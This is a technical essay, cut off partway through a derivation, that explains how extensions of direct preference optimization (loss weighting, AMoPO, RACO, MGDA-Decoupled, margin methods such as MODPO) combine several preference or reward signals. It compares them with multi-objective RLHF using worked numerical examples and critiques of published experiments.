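# Combining several preference or reward signals with extensions of DPO, and how much of RLHF's flexibility they recover

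## What several reward models allow, and what DPO leaves out

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a rater preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that this model scores highly. DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the labels, with an ordinary classification loss.

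The shortcut is a drawback for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone wants more than one thing from a model. Developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, correct, short and in the right format. With RLHF, they can build a scorer for each of these qualities and decide how to add up the scores, or which score overrides which. Plain DPO has no stage for this. Researchers have since written many extensions of DPO that restore parts of this flexibility, including an exact DPO counterpart to the usual weighted sum of rewards. A developer with several preference datasets or scorers has to choose among these extensions, and that choice is easier with an understanding of what the scoring stage does in RLHF and where the derivation of DPO removes it.

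### RLHF in two steps

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. In the first step, raters compare pairs of its responses and developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y). Raters supply choices and not numbers, so the fit needs an assumption to connect the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from the statistics of paired comparisons in the 1950s:

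P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal rewards, raters split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, 73% of them choose A, and if it is higher by 4, 98% do. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. This formula uses only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the loss.

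In the second step the language model π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts π to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. Beta sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. For a long time, the standard algorithm for optimizing this objective was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

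### How DPO removes the reward model

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The distribution π_r is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is the optimum because the objective equals −β times the divergence between π and π_r, plus a term that does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

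The formula is of little direct use, because the rescaling term Z(x), called the partition function, is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. The last move is to put the model in training, π, where the unknown optimum stood, and fit it to the labels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the DPO loss is

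−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the reward-model loss from the first step of RLHF, with the reward replaced by the log ratio β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], called the implicit reward. Once trained, the language model can also score responses. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

DPO worked well in its original tests. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The tests used models of at most 6 billion parameters, and each pair of responses had a single preference label.

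One condition of the equivalence with RLHF is that π can be any distribution, but a network with a finite number of parameters cannot represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which is the best, even though the labels follow the true rewards. The average reward ends up below its starting value. So the result can depend on which pairs are common in the data, which matters when pooling datasets of unequal size.

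A different worry concerns the reference model. The optimum formula implies that

log[π_r(A)/π_r(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If the reference model favours the worse response strongly enough, the optimum does too, and the DPO loss can fall while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in this case. That conclusion looks too strong, because the substitution in the derivation is an identity that holds whichever response the optimum favours, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum also favours the worse response. They are still right to warn that a falling DPO loss doesn't prove the model now ranks the better response first.

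### Several rewards, one sum

Multi-objective RLHF changes little in this pipeline. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how raters give feedback on each dimension separately and developers fit one reward model per objective. The second step of RLHF then runs on a weighted sum of the rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1.

Each choice of weights sets one trade-off between the objectives. People prefer different trade-offs, so developers repeat the reinforcement learning with many weightings to produce a family of language models. Ideally, the family traces the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without making another worse, and users pick the model that suits them. The reward models can be reused for every weighting, but each weighting requires a full training run.

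A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take two responses to one prompt, A and B. Objective 1 (say helpfulness) favours A by 1 reward unit. Objective 2 (say harmlessness) favours B by 4. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined reward of A minus that of B is

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25

Multi-objective RLHF therefore narrowly prefers B, even though the objective with three times the weight favours A. The later sections test each method on this pair, with beta = 1 and a reference model indifferent between A and B. With these settings, the optimum gives B 56% of the two responses' combined probability and A 44%. The indifference matters because if the reference model favoured A by more than 0.25 in log-odds, A would stay ahead even at the optimum, and the result would reflect the reference model more than the method.

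Sums of this kind are in current use. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several recent models trained on a mix of reward sources. Kimi k1.5, for instance, combined automatic correctness checks with learned reward models, and added a length reward with its own explicit weight. Researchers also reduce several rewards to one number without using fixed weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several methods, including weights that change during training, Lagrangian relaxation (which raises the weight on an objective while the model breaks a limit on it) and Tchebycheff scalarization (which focuses on the objective furthest from its target).

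Even a plain sum of rewards can lose information during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one group of two responses has reward totals of 0 and 1, and another has 0 and 2 because its better response met two criteria instead of one. Standardising turns both pairs into −1 and +1. *GDPO* (2026) identifies this loss and avoids it by standardising each reward separately before adding them. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also directs each reward to the words that its checker examined, whereas GDPO spreads it evenly over the response. Both methods need the training algorithm to receive the rewards as separate numbers.

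### A rule in place of a sum

Nothing obliges a developer to add rewards up. The best-documented early case is Meta's family of chat models from 2023, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes in detail. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since a single model has trouble doing well on both when they conflict. It then joined them by a rule:

- if the prompt carries a tag for prompts that might elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score;
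- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

The result was rescaled to keep training stable and in balance with the KL penalty, then used as the reward for PPO.

If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward is 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16. No pair of weights produces that behaviour, because in a weighted sum enough helpfulness can always offset some harm, and a given gain in safety always adds the same amount. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness has no effect below the safety threshold, and extra safety has no effect above it. The threshold was a compromise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that fell below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a researcher's commentary from the time, identified cases where the two models disagree sharply as the rule's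 weak spot. The rule does settle those cases, but the reward jumps abruptly at the threshold.

Newer rules for combining rewards tend to act as gates that a response must pass to earn anything. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes training in which a model can look up safety rules before it answers. A response that presents invented rules as ones the model looked up gets a total reward of 0, whatever it earned for safety or compliance. One baseline in *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, uses different formulas for benign and harmful prompts. The agent earns a reward on a benign prompt only if it uses a tool, and on a harmful prompt only if it refuses and uses no tools.

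### Six abilities of explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is any separate function that scores a response to a prompt. Having one or more allows six things that a DPO extension might or might not recover.

1. Accept any scoring function: a developer can reward a readability formula, or a program that checks whether code runs, without collecting a single human label.
2. Keep the strength of a preference: in the example pair, harmlessness wins with a third of the weight because its gap is 4 and the other gap is 1.
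3. Change the weights without new labels: with weights of 0.85 and 0.15 the same two rewards give +0.25 and favour A, and no rater has to look at the pair again.
4. Impose limits and non-linear rules: below a safety score of 0.15, no amount of helpfulness could rescue a response in Meta's training.
5. Score fresh samples during training: a reward model can judge a response that the language model wrote a moment ago and that no person has read.
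6. Inspect and replace each signal separately: a developer who finds that the safety model rewards any answer with an apology in it can retrain that model and leave the helpfulness model alone.

Plain DPO offers none of these in full. All that its loss takes from each comparison is which response won.

Reinforcement learning can use any scoring function, because it needs only the number the function returns. DPO needs pairs of responses with one marked as better. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives reading level as an example of an objective that developers can tune with RLHF but not with DPO, unless they pay people to label for it. The scorer can do the labelling instead. Rafailov and colleagues did this themselves in one experiment, where a sentiment classifier decided which of two film reviews was more positive, and *RUBAS* trains its DPO baseline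 on responses scored by its own reward, with 12 candidates per prompt. This method keeps the order of the scores but loses their size. Badrinath and colleagues also prove that recovering a complete ranking of n responses from pairs takes on the order of n log n comparisons per prompt, whereas a scorer needs only n scores. I would give that bound less weight than the loss of size, because it applies to exact recovery, which hardly anyone needs from a language model.

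Losing the size of each preference matters more when there are several objectives. For the example pair, one dataset says that A beats B and the other that B beats A, but neither records the reward gaps of 1 and 4. In principle, repeated labels could reveal the gaps, since under Bradley-Terry a hundred raters would split about 73 to 27 on the first objective and 98 to 2 on the second, but one label per pair can't show that split. DPO also starts with every implicit reward at zero, so weak and strong preferences get the same weight in the first update. Meta's figures suggest how much information is lost. Its raters marked each choice on a four-point scale. On safety comparisons, the safety reward model matched their choice 94.3% of the time when they called the winner "significantly better", and 55.3% of the time when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Meta used these ratings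 in reward-model training by requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences, but the plain DPO loss has no term for preference strength.

Changing the weights is also difficult with DPO, because the preference labels already reflect a particular trade-off. A label that ranks B above A overall is correct at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but wrong at 0.85 and 0.15. New weights therefore require revised labels. RLHF avoids this step, but the language model needs retraining with either method.

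Limits are hard to enforce with DPO because of the cancellation that made the method possible. The loss compares two responses without an absolute standard, so it favours one even when both are bad. In Meta's safety dataset, both responses were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons. Training on such a pair raises the less dangerous response relative to the other, but nothing in the loss marks both as unacceptable. It is also hard to put a threshold on the implicit reward afterwards, because the derivation fixes that reward only up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.15 may therefore mean different things on different prompts. Any reward model fitted to comparisons alone has the same ambiguity, but Meta could check its threshold against labelled examples before training the language model, whereas DPO has no scorer to check at that stage.

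DPO learns from a fixed set of responses labelled beforehand, so it cannot learn from fresh samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with fresh samples can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. An explicit reward model can score fresh samples, but *Llama 2* warns that its accuracy can drop quickly as the language model's style drifts away from the text the reward model was trained on. Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches to keep the reward model accurate.

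Separate reward models can also be inspected one at a time. Meta tested its two on held-out comparisons and found, for example, that the helpfulness model was nearly as good on safety pairs (62.8% correct) as the safety model (64.5%). DPO's implicit reward can be tested in this way too, but only after training, because it is computed from the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a study of attempts to correct biased rewards, runs into this problem because a correction meant to act on the reward before training has no reward to act on. DPO also produces only one implicit reward, however many objectives went into the labels. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), which deals with image generators, notes that keeping the objectives apart under standard DPO would take a separate model for each. If a DPO-trained model favours long answers, testing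 its implicit reward can confirm the bias but cannot show which dataset was responsible.

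## Merging labels, weighting losses and correcting gradients

Plain DPO expects one label per pair, so a developer with several objectives must first turn several signals into something the loss can use. How much of each signal remains depends mostly on the data, specifically whether the objectives share the same pairs and whether the data records how much better one response is or only which one was preferred.

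Public datasets differ on both counts. BeaverTails, a safety dataset, has two labels on each pair, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, with each response rated from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ratings are more flexible because developers can turn them into labels, but not the reverse. Many teams have neither kind of data, only one set of pairs with helpfulness labels and a different set with safety labels. For an objective such as brevity, developers can label pairs by counting words.

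### Merging the labels

The simplest method is to choose one overall winner for each pair before training, then run ordinary DPO. Suppose raters give response A a 4 for helpfulness and a 1 for harmlessness, and give B a 3 and a 5. The gaps match those in the example pair, 1 in A's favour and 4 in B's. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, A's total is 3.25 and B's is 3.5, so B wins, as it does under multi-objective RLHF.

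The merged label correctly favours B but doesn't record by how much. RLHF's optimum puts B ahead by only 0.25 in log-odds. The DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as B's lead grows, so only stopping training early or the influence of other pairs can hold the lead at 0.25. A small change in the weights can also reverse the label. The totals tie at weights of 0.80 and 0.20. If the weight on helpfulness is slightly below 0.80, DPO pushes the model towards B, and if it is slightly above, DPO pushes just as hard towards A, whereas RLHF's optimum moves smoothly through zero.

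If the data has labels but no ratings, the developer can only merge the labels by weighted vote. Here A wins, because the objective that favours it has 0.75 of the weight. With only two objectives, the merged labels are always those of the heavier one, so the lighter one has no effect.

Developers can also pool the datasets without changing the labels. The dataset sizes then implicitly set the weights. If three quarters of the pooled pairs come from the helpfulness set, the training step is on average the same as with explicit weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) split UltraFeedback into one dataset per objective. The datasets differed in size because the researchers dropped every pair whose two ratings tied, and ties are more common for some objectives than for others. They repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that each training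 step had a batch for every objective.

Their experiments also include a merged-label baseline, which trains on the sum of the four ratings. With Gemma-2-2b-it (2.6 billion parameters), the baseline did no better than the untrained model on instruction following and slightly worse on helpfulness, while weighting four separate losses equally improved both a little. All the differences are small, and the four objectives in UltraFeedback mostly agree, so this is only weak evidence against merging.

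### What a weighted loss learns

Loss weighting keeps the labels separate. It computes one DPO loss per objective, multiplies each by its weight and adds them:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

A few lines of algebra show why this leads to a different model from the weighted sum of rewards in multi-objective RLHF, even though the two look similar.

Take one pair, and let z be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. Let pᵢ be the probability that a label for objective i favours A. The expected loss on the pair is

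−p̄ log σ(z) − (1 − p̄) log σ(−z), where p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − p̄, so the loss is lowest where

σ(z) = p̄

The model learns the weighted average of the preference probabilities. RLHF averages the rewards first, and σ converts the result to a probability only afterwards. The two orders can give different probabilities because σ is nonlinear.

For the example pair, p₁ is 0.731 and p₂ is 0.018, so the average is

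0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.018 = 0.553

which gives z = +0.21. The loss-weighted model puts A ahead, with 55% of the two responses' combined probability. Multi-objective RLHF, with the same weights and the same underlying preferences, puts B ahead with 56%.

This calculation assumes enough labels to reveal the probabilities. Usually each pair has one label per objective, and on this pair they are most likely to be A for helpfulness and B for harmlessness. Then p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, the average is just the weight w on the first objective, and

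z = log[w/(1 − w)]

With w = 0.75, z is 1.10 and A gets 75% of the probability. The formula no longer contains the reward gaps, so the result would be the same whether harmlessness favoured B by 0.4 or by 40. With equal weights, the two labels cancel and z is 0.

| Procedure | A's lead over B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards (multi-objective RLHF) | −0.25 | B |
| DPO on the winner by total rating | negative, with no fixed size | B |
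| DPO on a weighted vote of labels | positive, with no fixed size | A |
| Loss weighting, many labels per pair | +0.21 | A |
| Loss weighting, one label per objective | +1.10 | A |

A trained network falls somewhere between the last two rows, and A ranks higher either way. The network can't store a separate z for every pair, so it has to treat similar pairs alike. If helpfulness labels split 73 to 27 across many similar pairs, the network can learn that split even though no pair has more than one label.

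The reversal happens because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes its probability. Doubling the harmlessness gap from 4 to 8 doubles its effect on the sum of rewards, but moves the weighted average of probabilities by less than half a percentage point. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, A stays ahead whenever its helpfulness lead is more than log 2, or 0.69 reward units, however much safer B is. This is a serious problem for a developer who included the harmlessness objective to catch rare but severe harms.

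The problem goes away when all the gaps are small, because σ is nearly a straight line around zero. If both gaps in the example were a quarter as large, the weighted sum of rewards would be −0.06 and loss weighting would give −0.04, so both methods would put B narrowly ahead. Loss weighting is therefore a fair substitute for multi-objective RLHF when most preferences are mild and raters often disagree, but it works poorly when some preferences are overwhelming.

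The formula also applies only to pairs that have labels for both objectives. If the helpfulness pairs and the safety pairs are different, the loss never sets a trade-off on any one of them. The model works one out indirectly, by generalising from both sets at once, and no weight directly controls the outcome. (The same averaging happens when a dataset pools labels from people who disagree, which a later section takes up.)

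Loss weighting does improve on merging in some ways. A developer can try new weights by changing two numbers and retraining, without new labels. Each objective also keeps its own loss, so the developer can track that loss on held-out pairs and replace a bad dataset without touching the others. Zhou and colleagues used loss weighting as a baseline for the margin method described in the next section, which is designed to optimize the weighted sum of rewards itself.

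### Letting the model set the weights

Developers rarely know in advance which weights they want, and one answer is to let the weights vary during training. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, do this with a loss that needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. For each objective k, they rewrite the prompt so that it tells the model to focus on that objective and to produce a response with a given score. The loss is

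−Σ αₖ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|xₖ) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|xₖ) )

where xₖ is the rewritten prompt and |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The average log-probability per token takes the place of DPO's implicit reward. It comes from SimPO, an earlier variant of DPO, and saves the memory that a reference model would take up. It also removes the explicit anchor that keeps the trained model near its starting point.

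AMoPO bases the weights αₖ on the model's own confidence. For each objective, it computes the mean and variance of the probabilities the model gives to the response tokens, then draws a number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. A softmax turns the draws into positive weights that add up to 1. Because token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the weights tend to stay fairly close to equal. For example, with three objectives and mean probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, draws exactly at the means give weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

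This isn't obviously a good rule, because a model's confidence in its tokens has no clear connection with how much users care about an objective or how much the model still has to improve on it. The rule even gives more weight to an objective on which the model is already confident. As written, the formula also treats the same response as the winner under every objective, so a contested pair like A and B needs an overall winner before training starts.

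Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings on several dimensions, and added instruction-following scores from GPT-4o. They report that AMoPO beats state-of-the-art baselines by 28.5% and scales from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their main benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-bench, use GPT-4o to judge general answer quality. Gains on them are useful but don't show that AMoPO balances objectives well, because none of these benchmarks scores helpfulness and correctness separately. Liu and colleagues say that other weighting schemes can replace the random draw, so a developer could keep the loss and supply fixed weights.

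### Correcting the gradients

Other methods keep the losses unchanged but change how training combines them. Each loss has a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step against either gradient alone then raises the other loss. Loss weighting adds the gradients in proportion to the weights, and a step based on the sum may harm one objective even when another direction would improve both.

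RACO, short for reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives, looks for that other direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, built it on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. The developer supplies the weights wᵢ and a correction radius c between 0 and 1. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and compute each objective's DPO loss and its gradient gᵢ.
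2. Form the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ. Loss weighting would use this as it is.
3. Find the mixture G = Σ pᵢgᵢ, with non-negative pᵢ that add up to 1, that minimises G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. The solution puts most weight on whichever objective g₀ serves worst.
4. Clip the mixture: replace each pᵢ by wᵢ if it is larger than wᵢ.
5. Rescale the clipped mixture to length c‖g₀‖, add it to g₀, and move the parameters against the total.

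Steps 3 and 5 are CAGrad adapted to user-chosen weights, except for the clipping, which RACO adds. In effect, CAGrad searches the directions within c‖g₀‖ of g₀ for the one that gives the least-improved objective the largest improvement. With two objectives, step 3 has a closed-form solution that needs only the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them, so it takes little compute.

Chen and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why clipping is needed. It has two prompts with two responses each, and the two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, disagree on both prompts. The model has one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds between its two responses. At the chosen starting point, the gradients are (1, −1.76) for the first objective and (−1, 0.24) for the second, so the weighted gradient is (−0.9, 0.14). CAGrad gives 69% of its correction to the first objective, which the user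 weighted at 5%, and the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping cuts the first coefficient from 0.69 to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.31, so the correction points in nearly the same direction as the weighted gradient.

### Does RACO beat loss weighting?

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO on two tasks. The first used summaries of Reddit posts, with human labels for quality and an automatic rule that favored the shorter summary for conciseness. The two labels conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 examples. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. When the weights were unequal, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the heavier objective at the other's expense, whereas RACO improved both. RACO also had the best trade-off curve on both models. It again outperformed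 both methods when the researchers replaced conciseness with faithfulness to the original post and had two judge models score newly written summaries.

The second task was balancing helpfulness against harmlessness on BeaverTails, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained both the instruction-tuned and the base versions, first teaching the base versions to answer questions. GPT-5.1 compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. Each cell in the table gives RACO's win rate in percent, first against loss weighting and then against AMoPO.

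| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.9 / 78.9 | 50.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.8 / 43.4 | 64.5 / 49.4 | 53.6 / 54.2 |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 47.6 / 45.8 | 48.8 / 47.0 | 54.8 / 63.9 |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | 57.8 / 66.3 | 59.0 / 71.1 | 70.5 / 76.5 |

RACO loses 6 of the 24 comparisons, including 2 of the 12 against loss weighting. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's preference for harmlessness. They say that at high harmlessness weights, RACO gives up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. That may be right, but it doesn't fully explain why RACO also loses with Gemma3-4B-Instruct at equal weights.

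The small number of test prompts is a bigger problem. Allowing for rounding, every published win rate is a multiple of 1/166, which suggests 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. With a sample that size, a result has to be about 11 points away from 50% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only three of the wins over loss weighting are that large. RACO's average win rate of 57% against loss weighting still favours it, but individual cells are weak evidence. RACO's average against AMoPO is 60%, so these results give no reason to think that AMoPO's version of the weighted loss is better than the plain one.

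The theory is less favourable to RACO than its description suggests. The main theorem shows that any point the algorithm converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the weighted gradient is zero. Such a point is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves every objective at once. But Chen and colleagues also prove that every critical point of the weighted loss is Pareto-critical, so plain loss weighting has the same guarantee. The bound on the speed of convergence is looser for RACO, by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), or 2.8 at c = 0.8. A second theorem shows that clipping can speed up training with two objectives, but it compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad rather than with loss weighting.

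Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof covers training on exact gradients, not on the random batches that real training uses.

Both methods therefore move toward the same kind of point, but the toy problem shows how they can still look different. The last row of this table comes from the formula for the optimum of loss weighting, and the other rows are Chen and colleagues' figures.

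| | Loss on objective 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss on objective 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Loss weighting, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Minimum of the weighted loss | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

After 100 steps, loss weighting has nearly converged but RACO has not, and RACO's better treatment of the objective with the smaller weight is temporary. The same may be true in the summary experiment. Its training curves end at about 1,400 steps, which is a single pass through the data at 64 pairs per batch, so the models it compares had probably not converged.

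When the example pair is the only training data, the model can move either towards A or towards B, and each direction helps one objective and hurts the other. RACO's correction then points directly against the weighted gradient and multiplies the step by 1 − c. At c = 0.4, the model moves at 60% of the normal speed towards z = +0.21, the same endpoint as loss weighting, with A ahead. If the two gradients pointed the same way, the correction would instead lengthen the step to 140%. RACO therefore learns faster where the objectives agree than where they conflict.

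That could well be where the gain on the summaries comes from. Chen and colleagues measured quality and conciseness by the average of σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)) over held-out pairs. When the two labels conflict on a pair, the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness, so the two scores add up to 1 and no method can improve both. If RACO raises both averages, the improvement must come from the roughly 40% of pairs on which the labels agree. This is a real benefit, and loss weighting apparently missed some of it in the same number of steps, but it is not a better resolution of the conflicts.

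RACO's gain could also be real if its path leads to better critical points. The loss surface of a large network has many such points, and methods that follow different paths may settle at different ones. Existing experiments don't separate this possible effect from that of stopping early. Chen and colleagues swept c for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models, whereas loss weighting has no such setting. A fair test would give loss weighting a comparable search over learning rates and training lengths. In an independent reproduction attempt, *RACO reproduction bundle*, ai-sherpa wrote new code to compare loss weighting, CAGrad and RACO on BeaverTails with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The bundle's description gives the settings but no results.

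A developer who already has a loss-weighted pipeline can reasonably try RACO if the lower-weighted objective gets worse during training. RACO takes the same data and weights. It won't make a strong preference count for more than a weak one, because each gᵢ is still the gradient of an ordinary DPO loss.

### Dropping the weights altogether

Vári-Kakas and colleagues raise a different problem with loss weighting. Suppose five objectives have equal weights, and four have similar gradients while the fifth's gradient points the other way. The summed gradient then follows the four, and if the fifth objective is harmlessness, training may sacrifice it even though nobody chose to. They treat this as a question of fairness between objectives and use the gradients to set the weights.

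Some gradient-correction methods build on the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. A step against that vector improves every objective, and if the shortest average is zero, no such step exists. MGDA is known to favour short gradients. When training has nearly satisfied an objective, its gradient is tiny, so MGDA gives it almost all the weight and progress on the others stalls. A common repair, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues call MGDA-Normalised, first scales every gradient to the same length, but this treats a finished objective as just as urgent as a neglected one.

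MGDA-Decoupled, their own version, divides each gradient by its loss to compute the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. The ratio of loss to gradient length is a rough estimate of how far an objective is from its optimum, so objectives further away get more weight. The ratio works best when the losses share a scale, as they do here because all are DPO losses.

On a toy problem with two adjustable numbers, MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA-Normalised, 823 for GroupDRO, which raises the weight of whichever objective has the highest loss, and 1,201 for equal weights. Standard MGDA never reached it. The two objectives in this problem have the same optimum, so it tests speed but not how well a method handles a real trade-off.

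The differences were much smaller on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best-rated response in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) of Gemma-2-2b-it by 2.3 points from 13.8%, and was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain. It raised the rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by 4.7 points from −64.1%, compared with 4.1 points for MGDA-Normalised, and every method produced a significant gain for this model.

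MGDA-Decoupled did better than equal fixed weights on all four objectives with both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. The gains per objective were 0.3 to 0.7 points for Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 for Qwen. The paper's significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, so it is unclear whether gaps this small would recur in a second training run.

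They also point out why the dataset may understate the method's benefit. The four objectives use the same responses and overlap heavily, especially honesty and truthfulness, so their gradients seldom conflict. Keeping training stable also required setting beta, the strength of the penalty, to 0.5. A high beta pulls every objective towards the reference model, which makes the gradients look more alike than the preferences behind them are.

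The absence of weights is a serious limitation for a developer who knows which trade-off to aim for. On the example pair, MGDA-Decoupled would not change the model. The model starts out indifferent, so the two losses are equal and their gradients point in opposite directions, which means some weighted average of the gradients is zero. This is correct by the algorithm's own standard, because any move towards A or B would make one of the objectives worse. Multi-objective RLHF still moves to B, because the weighted reward gained on one objective exceeds the weighted reward lost on the other.

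Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards the size of the gaps between UltraFeedback's ratings, and they suggest that future methods could use the numerical ratings directly.

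## Adding other rewards as a margin in the DPO loss

Loss weighting puts A ahead on the example pair because it averages probabilities and not rewards. An obvious remedy is to keep each reward gap as a number and put that number into the loss. Several extensions of DPO do this with a margin m:

−log σ(z_w − m)

Here z_w is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With m = 0, this is plain DPO. If m is positive, z_w must be larger before the loss becomes small, and if m is negative, a smaller z_w is enough. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses this formula as a common form for several methods, including SimPO, which applies the same margin to every pair.

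A constant margin can't carry information about a second objective, so the relevant methods compute a separate margin for each preference pair. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), from Zhou and colleagues, computes the margin from the rewards for the other objectives. ODPO (DPO with an offset) computes it from how much better the preferred response is than the rejected one. Of the two, only MODPO has the same optimum as maximizing the weighted sum of rewards.

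### From the weighted sum to the margin

MODPO repeats the derivation of DPO with the weighted sum as the reward. For two objectives, the optimal model π satisfies

w₁r₁(x,y) + w₂r₂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose a developer has preference labels for objective 1 (helpfulness) and a reward model for objective 2 (harmlessness). The labels depend on r₁ alone, so the next step is to solve for r₁:

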